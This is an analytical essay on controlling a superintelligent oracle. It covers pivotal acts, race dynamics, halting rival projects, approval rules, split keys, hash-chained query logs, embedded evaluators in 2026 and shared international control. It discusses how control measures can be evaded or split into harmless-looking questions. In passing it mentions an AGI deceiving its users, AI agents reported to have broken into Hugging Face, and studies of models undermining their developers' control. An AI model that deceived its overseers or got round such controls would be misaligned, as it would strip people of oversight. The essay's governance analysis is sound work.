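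A researcher who favored oracles agreed that letting everyone have one would not work, but replied that after the first oracle, people would realize superintelligence was possible while they could still do something about it. They might then start to take safety seriously. Researchers could also use the oracle for experiments, whereas anyone who tried to build a safe agent directly would have to get the theory right without a chance to test it.

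The skeptic doubted that these experiments needed an oracle that could answer any question, since a more limited AI might be enough. Another participant worried that developers who followed safety guidelines for oracles would think they had dealt with the whole problem.

The controller can use the oracle to stop rivals only while its lead lasts. In a later discussion, one participant claimed that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already expected disaster if several organizations had one for long. On this view, the question is whether someone who has the only oracle for six months can save the world. Today's leading AI developers are about that far ahead of their followers. Researchers may prefer not to raise this question in public, because it sounds like a request to let them run the world.

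### Pivotal acts

A step that durably prevents others from causing an AI catastrophe is an example of a pivotal act. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* credits the definition to Yudkowsky. Its author first heard the term discussed in 2020, and the term spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021.

*Pivotal act*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines pivotal acts as those that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. The dealing continues until a red ace (a good outcome) or a black ace (a catastrophe) turns up. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that slowed the dealing by 1% would not. By this standard, a controller who used an oracle to cure cancer or make a billion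 dollars would not have performed a pivotal act, because other people would continue AI research.

Arbital also considers an oracle that can only prove theorems its users chose in advance. A computer checks each proof and then discards it, so the users learn only that the theorem is provable, which protects them from a hostile machine. But nobody has found a way to prevent a catastrophe by learning that certain theorems are provable. An oracle that answers in full would be much more useful because it could suggest many ways to stop rival projects, but this would also make whoever controls it much more dangerous.

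Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act applies even if the first AGI shares human values. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* explains that people will then be able to build more AGIs, and the later ones may not share those values.

### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepted this danger but rejected a common response to it, that the first team with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022) argues that the team does not have to do everything itself. The team could show what its systems can do to influential outsiders who had not believed it possible, and those outsiders could then help introduce regulation.

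He also thought that merely planning such an act would do harm. A team that sees itself as against the world will find it hard to work with other institutions. As it grows, its members may start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Departing employees will tell competitors about the plan, and the competitors will take more risks to avoid losing.

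Most of this applies to an oracle, because Critch considered it risky and frightening for an AGI to carry out "or even prescribe" an attack on other people's hardware. One of his reasons was that the AGI might be deceiving its users, which a truthful oracle would not do, but rival projects would still have reason to fear an attack.

A short post, *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics*, uses game theory to examine how such plans affect racing. The post warns that its results were not carefully checked, but a small example is easy to work out by hand. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. A project has a 0.6 probability of causing a disaster, which both developers value at −1. Building the first safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the other developer, and both get 0 if neither races.

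If whoever builds the first safe AI can stop all other projects, only the first project to finish can cause a disaster, even if both race. A developer whose rival is racing can then expect −0.6 if it stays out and −0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.4 if it joins, so it joins. If the winner cannot stop the loser, both projects run to the end, and the chance that both avoid a disaster is only 0.16. Joining is then worth −0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = −0.76, which is worse than −0.6, so the developer stays out.

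With these numbers, neither developer would start a race alone, because racing alone is worth −0.2. But if a pivotal act is possible, each will race if it merely suspects that the other is racing. The effect depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of disaster were 0.2, both would race in either case.

### Replies to Critch

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to do it. In a June 2022 follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested changing the world's direction through many acts by many people and institutions, which would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. One of his examples was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI agents.

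Yudkowsky replied to Critch that this only sounded gentler because it was vague. He asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. His own example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs" (the chips that do most AI computing), and he said he had chosen it to be frank about how frightening such acts are. His demand for detail is fair, and an oracle's controller could meet it better than Critch could, by asking the oracle for a detailed plan and publishing it for others to judge.

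A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objected that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who want one team to act alone mostly agree that a body such as the United Nations would be better, but they do not expect to persuade it in time. Critch's answer is to show outsiders the evidence. This would be easier with an oracle than with most AI, because a correct solution to a famous problem is hard to dismiss, but governments might still not respond within six months.

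Another commenter distinguished two meanings of "safer". A project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but somebody else may still cause one. Suppose an attempt to halt other projects has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise reduces the danger from those projects to 10%. The total risk is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%. The attempt is worthwhile if the danger without it is 60%, but not if it is 15%. Much of the disagreement is about how great the danger would be without the attempt, which nobody knows.

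Some critics thought the concept of a pivotal act was misleading. One commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* argued that it encourages people to look for heroic actions, though people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. A reader of Critch's first post asked why a leading project could not improve people's defenses instead, for example by producing vaccines against engineered viruses. The controller would then not have to stop anyone, but the defenses would have to work against every later AI, including ones more capable than the oracle.

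Critch's case seems stronger for an oracle than for the systems he had in mind. A team with a superhuman agent might be able to shut down its rivals without help, but an oracle's controller would need officials, engineers or soldiers to do it, and so would have to persuade other people anyway.

### Agreement, inducement and coercion

An oracle's controller could try to stop rival AI projects by reaching an agreement with them, by giving them a reason to quit, or by force.

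| Method | What people must do beyond getting advice | Who bears the cost | What might make it legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Negotiate, pass laws, admit inspectors | Everyone who gives up a project or opens a site to inspection | Free consent, and the same limits for the controller |
| Inducement | Pay owners to stop, or sell something better | The controller at first, then perhaps its customers | Owners can refuse, and regulators can prevent a monopoly |
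| Coercion | Disable a project or threaten its owners | The target, its customers and bystanders | A public authority acts under rules set in advance |

An oracle could help rivals reach an agreement by designing an inspection method that detects dangerous training but reveals few other secrets, which arms control for AI still lacks. Rivals would have little reason to trust a method from the controller's oracle, so their own experts would need to be able to check the design, though checking a design is often much easier than inventing one.

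An oracle could also suggest terms for a halt that every government would accept. But if the controller used it to offer each of the other governments the least it would accept, they might agree but feel cheated, which would give them more reason to break the agreement later. Sharing some of the oracle's medical and economic advice could make a halt more attractive to them.

The closest current evidence comes from talks between the United States and China. On 21 September 2026, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* reported that negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations. Days later, the two countries agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue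 and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the US and China to use their dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He expected Presidents Trump and Xi to take the dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen the following week.

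This suggests that rivals can agree to talk about superintelligence and warn each other of accidents, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a halt. An incident channel depends on each side reporting its own accidents, so it would not reveal a secret project. According to The Straits Times, Trump also said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An oracle could help design a better agreement, but the leading country would still have to want the agreement, and an oracle might make it even less willing to give up its lead.

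Inducement avoids some of these problems because the controller can deal with one project at a time. It could use the money it earned from the oracle's advice to buy AI companies and close their riskiest projects. But buyouts would reward people for starting new projects. If every two buyouts led to one new project, a controller facing ten projects would end up paying for about twenty. If each buyout led to one or more new projects, it would never finish. Engineers from the closed projects would still know how to build an agent, and a government that considered its project vital to national security would probably not sell it at any price.

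The controller could instead try to outcompete the other projects by selling the oracle's answers so cheaply that investors lost interest in agents. Customers would benefit for a while. However, many customers want an agent because it acts without waiting for a person, which an oracle cannot do. The controller would also have to withhold answers that helped customers build agents, and it might raise prices once its competitors had gone. A court might reasonably see the plan as an attempt to create a monopoly.

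Coercion could range from legal threats to sabotage or military force. The oracle could identify a project's weak points, but the controller would still need people or machines to attack them, and a strong state could retaliate. An attack might also harm bystanders, such as patients at a hospital that used the same data center. States already have reasons to threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage, and an attack by the controller would strengthen those reasons.

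Emergency force is easiest to justify when a public body has set the conditions for it beforehand and can be held to account afterwards. For example, a court might order a data center to close after inspectors found a dangerous training run there. A private company that forced a rival's data center to close on its oracle's advice would be judging its own competitor. Even if the oracle had correctly predicted a catastrophe, the company's victims would have no way to tell whether the warning was real or an excuse.

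### How long a halt would last

Whichever method the controller chose, the halt would have to keep working. Suppose it covers n projects, and each has a probability q per year of escaping it and building a dangerous agent. If the escapes are independent, the halt holds for t years with probability

(1 − q)^(nt).

If each of ten projects has a 2% chance per year of breaking the halt, the probability that the halt lasts ten years is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The table shows how fewer projects or better inspection would change this probability.

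| Projects | Yearly chance that each escapes | Chance that the halt holds for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 2% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 94% |

Inspectors do not have to prevent every attempt. If 2% of projects try to escape each year and inspectors catch nine out of ten before they finish, 0.2% escape each year. To have a 90% chance of keeping all of ten projects from escaping for ten years, inspectors would have to reduce that rate to about 0.1%.

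The number of projects would be hard to keep fixed, because cheaper chips and better training methods would let more people build dangerous AI. If the number started at ten and doubled every two years, even an escape rate of 0.2% would give the halt only about a 22% chance of lasting ten years. Escapes also may not be independent. A collapse in relations between two major powers could free every project at once, however well the inspectors had worked until then.

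The odds are better if the halt only has to be temporary. Arbital counts even a temporary block on hostile superintelligences as a potential pivotal act, since it could give researchers time to learn how to build a safe one. If they needed only five years, a halt on ten projects would have a 36% chance of succeeding at a 2% escape rate and a 90% chance at 0.2%. An oracle might therefore help more by shortening the research than by making the halt stricter.

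The count must also include the controller's own project. Even if every rival obeyed the halt, a 2% chance each year that the controller would use its oracle to build an unsafe agent would leave the halt with only about an 82% chance of lasting ten years. Rivals asked to stop would want to know who could prevent the controller from using the oracle this way.

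## Approval rules, split keys and query logs

To prevent a controller from misusing an oracle, other people must help decide whether it answers, or at least find out afterwards what the controller asked. Banks, armies and laboratories already have rules like this, and engineers could build several of them into the oracle's computers. Each rule stops only some of the people who could misuse the oracle.

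### Following one question

Threshold authorization is a rule that at least k of n key-holders must agree before the system answers. Suppose a health official wants to ask a government's oracle how a new strain of influenza could become more infectious. She submits the exact question, her reason for asking it and a list of people who should see the answer. Seven key-holders read her proposal, and if at least five approve, the oracle unlocks for that question only.

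The answer goes only to the people on her list. The machine adds the question and answer to a query log designed to reveal any later changes. Reviewers who took no part in the approval then read the log and report anything suspicious.

| Step | Whom the rule stops | Who might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | An operator who asks out of curiosity | Someone who lies about her purpose |
| Approval | One official with a bad plan, or a few | Anyone who controls five key-holders |
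| Unlocking | An operator who enters a different question | A technician who can alter the machine or copy the model |
| Answer | Staff who want it for private use | A recipient who passes it on |
| Record | Someone who wants to hide an old question | Someone with a second, unrecorded oracle |
| Review | Someone who fears exposure | A controller who can dismiss the reviewers |

Approval rules and split keys can prevent misuse of the oracle. Query logs and reviews can only discourage it, so they would have little effect on a president who expected one answer to put her beyond the reach of any court.

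The key-holders also approve a question before anyone knows the answer. An official may want a vaccine, but the answer could describe a mutation that would help someone make a weapon. A second group could read each answer before it is released, although those readers would then know how to make the weapon.

### What nuclear locks do and do not prevent

The closest existing model is the control of nuclear weapons. Under the US armed forces' two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each member of a pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centers that control Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also requires a second crew in another center to do the same.

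Coded locks add a physical barrier. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A thief, an allied army that seizes a base, or a crew that decides to start a war cannot arm such a weapon without its code.

The protection depends on the people who set the codes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept an important Minuteman code set to eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

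None of these rules restrains the American president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The officers who receive the order check that it is genuine, using codes that identify the president, but they don't check whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but they might have only minutes to decide whether it is illegal.

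The designers of this system wanted to prevent unauthorized launches without slowing down authorized ones, because enemy missiles could arrive within half an hour. Strategic questions for an oracle are seldom that urgent, so the case for letting its controller decide alone is much weaker.

An oracle's controller would escape approval rules, just as the president does, if no outsiders could block him. A chief executive could require two employees to enter every question, then order both to enter his. If they refused, he could replace them or change the rule so that one approval was enough. Approval rules can bind him only if he can't reach the threshold without keys held by outsiders he can't dismiss, such as judges, opposition legislators or foreign states. Changing the rules must also take at least as many approvals as asking a question.

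### Splitting a key

Key-holders could enforce such a rule with cryptography instead of trusting one another to follow it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key among n people so that any k of them can recover it, while any k − 1 of them learn nothing about it.

His method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and so on. The secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point on the curve.

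Suppose the secret is 7 and any three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the system picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives 12, 21 and 34, so the three shares are 1, 10 and 1. To recover the secret, the holders multiply their shares by the weights 3, −3 and 1 and add the results:

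3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 × 1 = −26, which is 7 (mod 11), because −26 + 33 = 7.

The weights depend only on which points the holders have, so they are the same for every secret.

If only the first two holders cooperate, they know the secret is −27 plus the third share. A third share of 1 would make it 7, a share of 2 would make it 8, and the other nine shares would give the other nine secrets. All eleven secrets remain equally likely, so the two holders have learned nothing about the real one, and unlimited computing power wouldn't help them. A real system would replace 11 with an enormous prime number so that nobody could guess the key.

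In the basic method, somebody creates the key at the start, and the holders reassemble it each time they use it. Anyone who copies it at either moment no longer needs the others. Cryptographers have designed schemes that avoid this weakness by having the holders jointly sign each question without ever assembling the key. The oracle's computer then answers only questions that carry a valid signature.

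Splitting the key does not help if someone can copy the unlocked model. A technician who moved a copy to other computers could ask it anything. To prevent this, the engineers would have to keep the model encrypted everywhere except inside tamper-resistant hardware, and a two-person rule would have to cover the people who maintain that hardware. Also, if the key-holders let the controller ask for a cheaper way to train AI, he might be able to use the answer to build a second oracle without locks.

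### How many approvals to require

Requiring more approvals makes misuse harder but makes it easier to block legitimate questions. Suppose that each of seven key-holders has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, and that corrupt holders work together. If an answer requires k approvals, it takes k corrupt holders to force one through and 8 − k to block every question. The table shows the chance that enough holders are corrupt to do each.

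| Approvals needed | Chance that corrupt holders can force an answer | Chance that they can block every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to misuse an oracle than to leave it idle. With these numbers, raising the threshold from four to five is worthwhile if misuse is more than 9 times as bad as idleness, and raising it from five to six only if misuse is more than 729 times as bad. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship might well choose six. But people can replace key-holders who block everything, and a government that finds its oracle useless in an epidemic may abolish the rule.

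The calculation fails if the key-holders are not independent. If one patron appoints all seven and there is a 10% chance that he corrupts them together, the chance of misuse returns to 10%, the same as with a single key-holder. He does not need to appoint all seven. Suppose there is a 10% chance that his appointees are all corrupt together, and a separate 10% chance for each of the other holders. Under a five-of-seven rule, the chance of misuse is then about 0.5% if he appoints three, 2.7% if he appoints four, and 10% if he appoints five. Who appoints the key-holders therefore matters more than whether the threshold is four or five.

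Honest key-holders can also all make the same mistake if they read the same misleading proposal. The American court that approves secret surveillance for foreign intelligence usually hears only from the government. From 1979 to 2012 it turned down 11 of about 33,900 applications. Its defenders say judges often made officials change an application before approving it, so the figure overstates how easily the court agreed. An oracle's key-holders could reduce this risk by appointing someone to argue against each proposal.

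### Logs that reveal tampering

Reviewers can check what people asked only if nobody has changed the record. A hash function helps with this by turning a text of any length into a short number, its hash. In a chained log, each entry's hash also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where H is the hash function, rᵢ is the i-th record and hᵢ is its hash.

In a toy version of the chain, each hash is five times the previous hash plus the new record (mod 97), starting from 0. The records 12, 45 and 30 produce the hashes 12, 8 and 70. If someone later changes the first record to 13, the final hash becomes 95, and anyone who wrote down the 70 can tell that something has changed. But a forger could escape detection by also changing the second record to 40, which restores the second hash to 8 and the final hash to 70. Cryptographic hash functions make it practically impossible to find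 such a compensating change.

A controller who keeps the whole log could still rewrite a record and recalculate every later hash. Outsiders therefore need their own copies of the latest hash. From 1995 Surety, a company that offered a way to prove the date of a digital document, published a hash of its records every week in *The New York Times*. Anyone who wanted to falsify an old record unnoticed would also have had to change the newspapers in libraries. An oracle's operators could publish a hash every hour without revealing any questions, since nobody can reconstruct the log from the hash.

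An intact hash chain proves that nobody changed the entries after outsiders received the hash, but not that the log was complete in the first place. The machine could number every answer and withhold each one until the log had recorded it, but that would not reveal questions put to a second oracle.

Reviewers also need enough time and people to read the log. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the researchers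 had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

An oracle's log could be even harder to review. At one question per second, it would gain 86,400 entries a day, which would take 864 people to read if each read 100 a day. Requiring key-holders to approve every question in advance would reduce the number of entries, but it would also slow medical research. Key-holders might instead approve whole categories of routine questions and have reviewers read a random sample of the log. If reviewers read 5% of the entries, someone would have a 95% chance of escaping notice after asking one forbidden question, but only about an 8% chance after asking fifty.

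### Who may read the log

People who want an oracle to have a log may still disagree about who should see it. If anyone could read it, a terrorist could look up the influenza answer, and a foreign army could study the country's defenses. If only the controller's staff could read it, the log would protect the controller from his subordinates but wouldn't prevent him from misusing the oracle himself.

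The operators could publish the questions but not the answers. The questions alone would show, for example, that a president had asked how to postpone an election. But some questions need to stay secret, such as one that names a flaw in a bank's payment system. The operators could instead publish hashes of the log at once and the full text after twenty years. Historians could then check that nobody had altered the text, but the disclosure would come too late for anyone who had been overthrown with the oracle's help.

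Inspectors with security clearance could read everything immediately and report only violations. The public would have to trust them, and the controller might claim that their report contained secrets. It would help if the inspectors could announce that they had found a violation they were not allowed to describe. A court that the controller did not appoint could then decide what to release.

### Harmless questions that add up

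Key-holders who judge one question at a time can miss a plan that someone has divided into harmless parts, as can the guardrail for Scientist AI. One operator might ask which roads into the capital will be closed in May, another which regiments change commanders that month, and a third how long the television station could broadcast on emergency power. Each has an ordinary reason to ask, but together the answers would help someone plan a coup.

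Statisticians face a simple version of this problem with confidential databases. Suppose an office with ten employees allows questions about average pay but not about any one person's pay. Someone asks for the average of all ten, which is $50,000, and then for the average of the nine who are not directors, which is $45,000. All ten together earn $500,000 and the nine earn $405,000, so the only director earns $95,000, which neither answer reveals alone.

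A rule against the second question would have to take account of the first, even if a different person had asked it. Reviewers of an oracle's log would have to look for connections between the questions of all its users. In a salary database, simple arithmetic shows what a set of answers reveals, but nobody has a formula for which facts together would enable a coup. The separate limit that Bengio and colleagues proposed for a whole series of answers would require an estimate of what those answers make possible together.

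Reviewers could ask the oracle what its last thousand answers would let a person do that she could not do before. A superhuman oracle might detect connections that the reviewers would miss. But its answer could contain the complete forbidden plan, so they might ask only for the probability that the answers would help someone carry out a coup. They would need to be able to ask this without the controller's permission, because otherwise he could forbid the question.

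### Asking the public first

A committee can be corrupt or share the opinions of whoever appointed it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed publishing questions in advance and putting them to a vote that required, say, 90% approval. People whom an answer might harm could then object before the oracle gave it.

With such a high threshold, any group with more than a tenth of the votes can block a question that threatens it. An ethnic minority with 15% of the votes could, by voting together, block a question about how to expel it, but a minority with 5% would need help from others. The vote would also be much harder to corrupt than a committee of seven, because a controller who wanted an unpopular answer would have to persuade or deceive millions of people.

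The same threshold would block many good questions. A question about how to raise taxes fairly might fail because a tenth of voters expected to pay more. People who benefit from existing arrangements could use their veto to keep them. The vote would also take time, which matters in an epidemic. And if people had to vote on a question about how to repair a dangerous flaw in the power grid, attackers would learn where to look before the vote ended.

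Voters also judge the question without seeing the answer. They might approve "How can we reduce crime?" by a large majority, and the best answer might involve more surveillance than most of them would accept. A second vote on whether to follow the answer would help, but the controller would already have read it. The vote also wouldn't stop him from asking other questions in private, so the oracle would need a lock that he couldn't open alone.

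The proposal seems best suited to a few important questions about a society's future, which people can debate for months. A committee could handle routine questions under rules that the public had approved in the same way.

### What existed in 2026

Nobody had a superintelligent oracle in 2026, but AI companies were beginning to admit outsiders who could check on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slowing AI development so that safety work could keep up. He promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with about the same access as its employees. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.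 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to admit embedded evaluators too.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) expects evaluators to follow the decisions behind its models and speak directly to employees. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly at first, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026). On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should not have other significant business with leading AI companies or accept payment that depends on their findings.

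In November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and can choose which employees they speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four organizations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, though that part of the original idea comes closest to checking a controller.

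The companies and evaluators have also argued about publication. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is sensible for a software flaw, but if evaluators found that an oracle's controller was planning a coup, the delay would give him time to carry it out.

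Apollo Research won one useful protection, the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI removes evidence from a report, Apollo can say how the removal weakens the report's conclusions. Inspectors of an oracle's secret log would need the same right.

At the end of September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and behavior and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord also calls for internal controls, but it is voluntary and does not explain how the outside reviews should work.

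All these evaluators are more like reviewers of a log than key-holders, because they can criticize a company but cannot stop it from using its own model. They also mostly study whether the AI misbehaves, whereas with a truthful oracle the greater danger would be what its controller asked. A company that selects and pays its evaluators is like the patron who appoints the key-holders. Anthropic has proposed a partial solution for future legislation, which The Decoder reports would require evaluators without financial ties to the developer and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

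Illinois's audit law has an advantage over the accord and the companies' pledges, because a company cannot withdraw from a law when it becomes inconvenient. But an audit, like a log review, happens after the oracle has been used, and an auditor who can report a violation may have no power to stop the next question to the oracle. American states also generally cannot regulate how the federal government runs its programs, so a state audit law would do little to restrain a president who controlled a federal oracle.

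## Shared control by several states or institutions

Other countries could restrain a president who controlled an oracle if they owned part of it. Under shared control, no state or institution can decide alone what to ask the oracle. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, Bengio (2024) wrote that societies facing superintelligence would have to ask who will control it and to what ends. A treaty to share an oracle would have to answer both questions in detail.

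### What the members have to settle

If five states decide to build an oracle together, they have to choose who else may join. A few allies can reach agreement quickly, but the countries they leave out will fear the oracle almost as much as if one state owned it. Admitting rivals removes some of that fear but makes it easier for them to place spies on the staff.

The hardware has to be in some country, and that country's government will have the nearest police and soldiers. The members could put the hardware in the largest state, which would probably pay most of the cost, or in a small neutral one, or they could spread it over several countries.

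States will find it hard to choose questions together, because a question reveals what worries the state asking it. If one member asks how to defend a stretch of its border, the others learn which stretch it considers weak. That member will therefore want to ask in private, but then the others can't tell whether it asked about defense or invasion.

Even if all the members received every answer at the same moment, they would not gain equally, because members with factories and laboratories could build things that poorer members could not. To divide the gains fairly, they would have to share money and products as well as answers, for example by giving each member part of the profit from a new drug.

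A member may also leave. The others can stop sending it new answers but can't take back what it has already learned. North Korea accepted nuclear inspections, expelled the inspectors in 2002, withdrew from the treaty that required them and tested a bomb in 2006. If the departing member hosts the oracle and its troops surround the building, what happens next will depend less on the agreement to share control than on whether the machines still work.

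### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. A committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson, with a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June, added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

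Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up controls. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

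Neither order was safe for both sides. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check Soviet factories. Soviet leaders also expected to lose votes in an organization where the Americans had many more allies. Historians disagree about whether either government really wanted a deal, since Stalin was already building a bomb and the United States tested two more that July.

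Agreeing on who goes first would be even harder with an oracle. The Americans could have dismantled their bombs in front of inspectors, but a government that handed over its oracle could not prove that it had kept no copy. It would also keep every answer it had already received. States that want to share an oracle therefore have a much better chance of agreeing before anyone has finished building one.

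### Inspectors and open laboratories

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does much less than Baruch proposed. States keep their own reactors, and inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material into weapons. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so its inspectors know how large a loss is dangerous.

Inspectors would have to read an oracle's query log to learn what each question was for, because no measurement could show them. Few governments would let foreigners see that log, and even if they did, the owner would still choose the questions.

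CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a closer model of joint ownership. Twelve states founded it in 1954. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Each member state has one vote in its council, however much it pays. Committees of scientists judge proposals for experiments, and similar committees could judge medical or physics questions for an oracle.

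CERN can be this open because its findings, such as the mass of a particle, don't help anyone overthrow a government. Its 27-kilometre collider is also too large to steal, whereas a thief might copy an oracle onto a few disks. When CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 over the war in Ukraine, Russian physicists could still read its published results, so Russia lost far less than a state would if it lost access to a secret oracle.

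### Intelsat's bargain

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, suggests a different precedent because people will probably use AGI mostly for commercial purposes. Intelsat was the organization through which the United States and its allies built a global network of communications satellites. The Americans could have built it alone, but they wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from setting up a network that served only rich countries.

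In 1964, two years after Congress committed the country to a global system, the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them forever.

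In return for this early advantage, the United States promised to renegotiate. The definitive agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, an American company.

Copying Intelsat's voting rule would give more votes to members that asked the oracle more questions. The promise to renegotiate would also be less reassuring than it was for Intelsat, because a few years of majority control over an oracle might leave the other members with nothing to bargain with, whereas the same control over satellites did not make the United States dominant. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether members could enforce their commitments against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

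### What a vote is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose five states have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs 70 votes to pass. The largest member has a veto, because the others have only 60 votes in total. To pass a proposal, it needs 30 more votes, which it can get from the member with 25 votes and any one of the others, or from the three smallest members together.

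The Banzhaf index measures power by counting how often a member's vote is decisive, meaning that a combination of members able to pass a question would fail without it. Eight combinations of these members can pass a question. The largest member is decisive in all eight, the second largest in six, and each of the others in two. That makes 20 decisive votes, and each member's power is its share of the 20. The last column shows the result if a question needs only a simple majority.

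| Member's votes | Times decisive at 70 votes | Share of power at 70 votes | Share of power with a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 40% | 50% |
| 25 | 6 | 30% | 17% |
| 15 | 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 8% |

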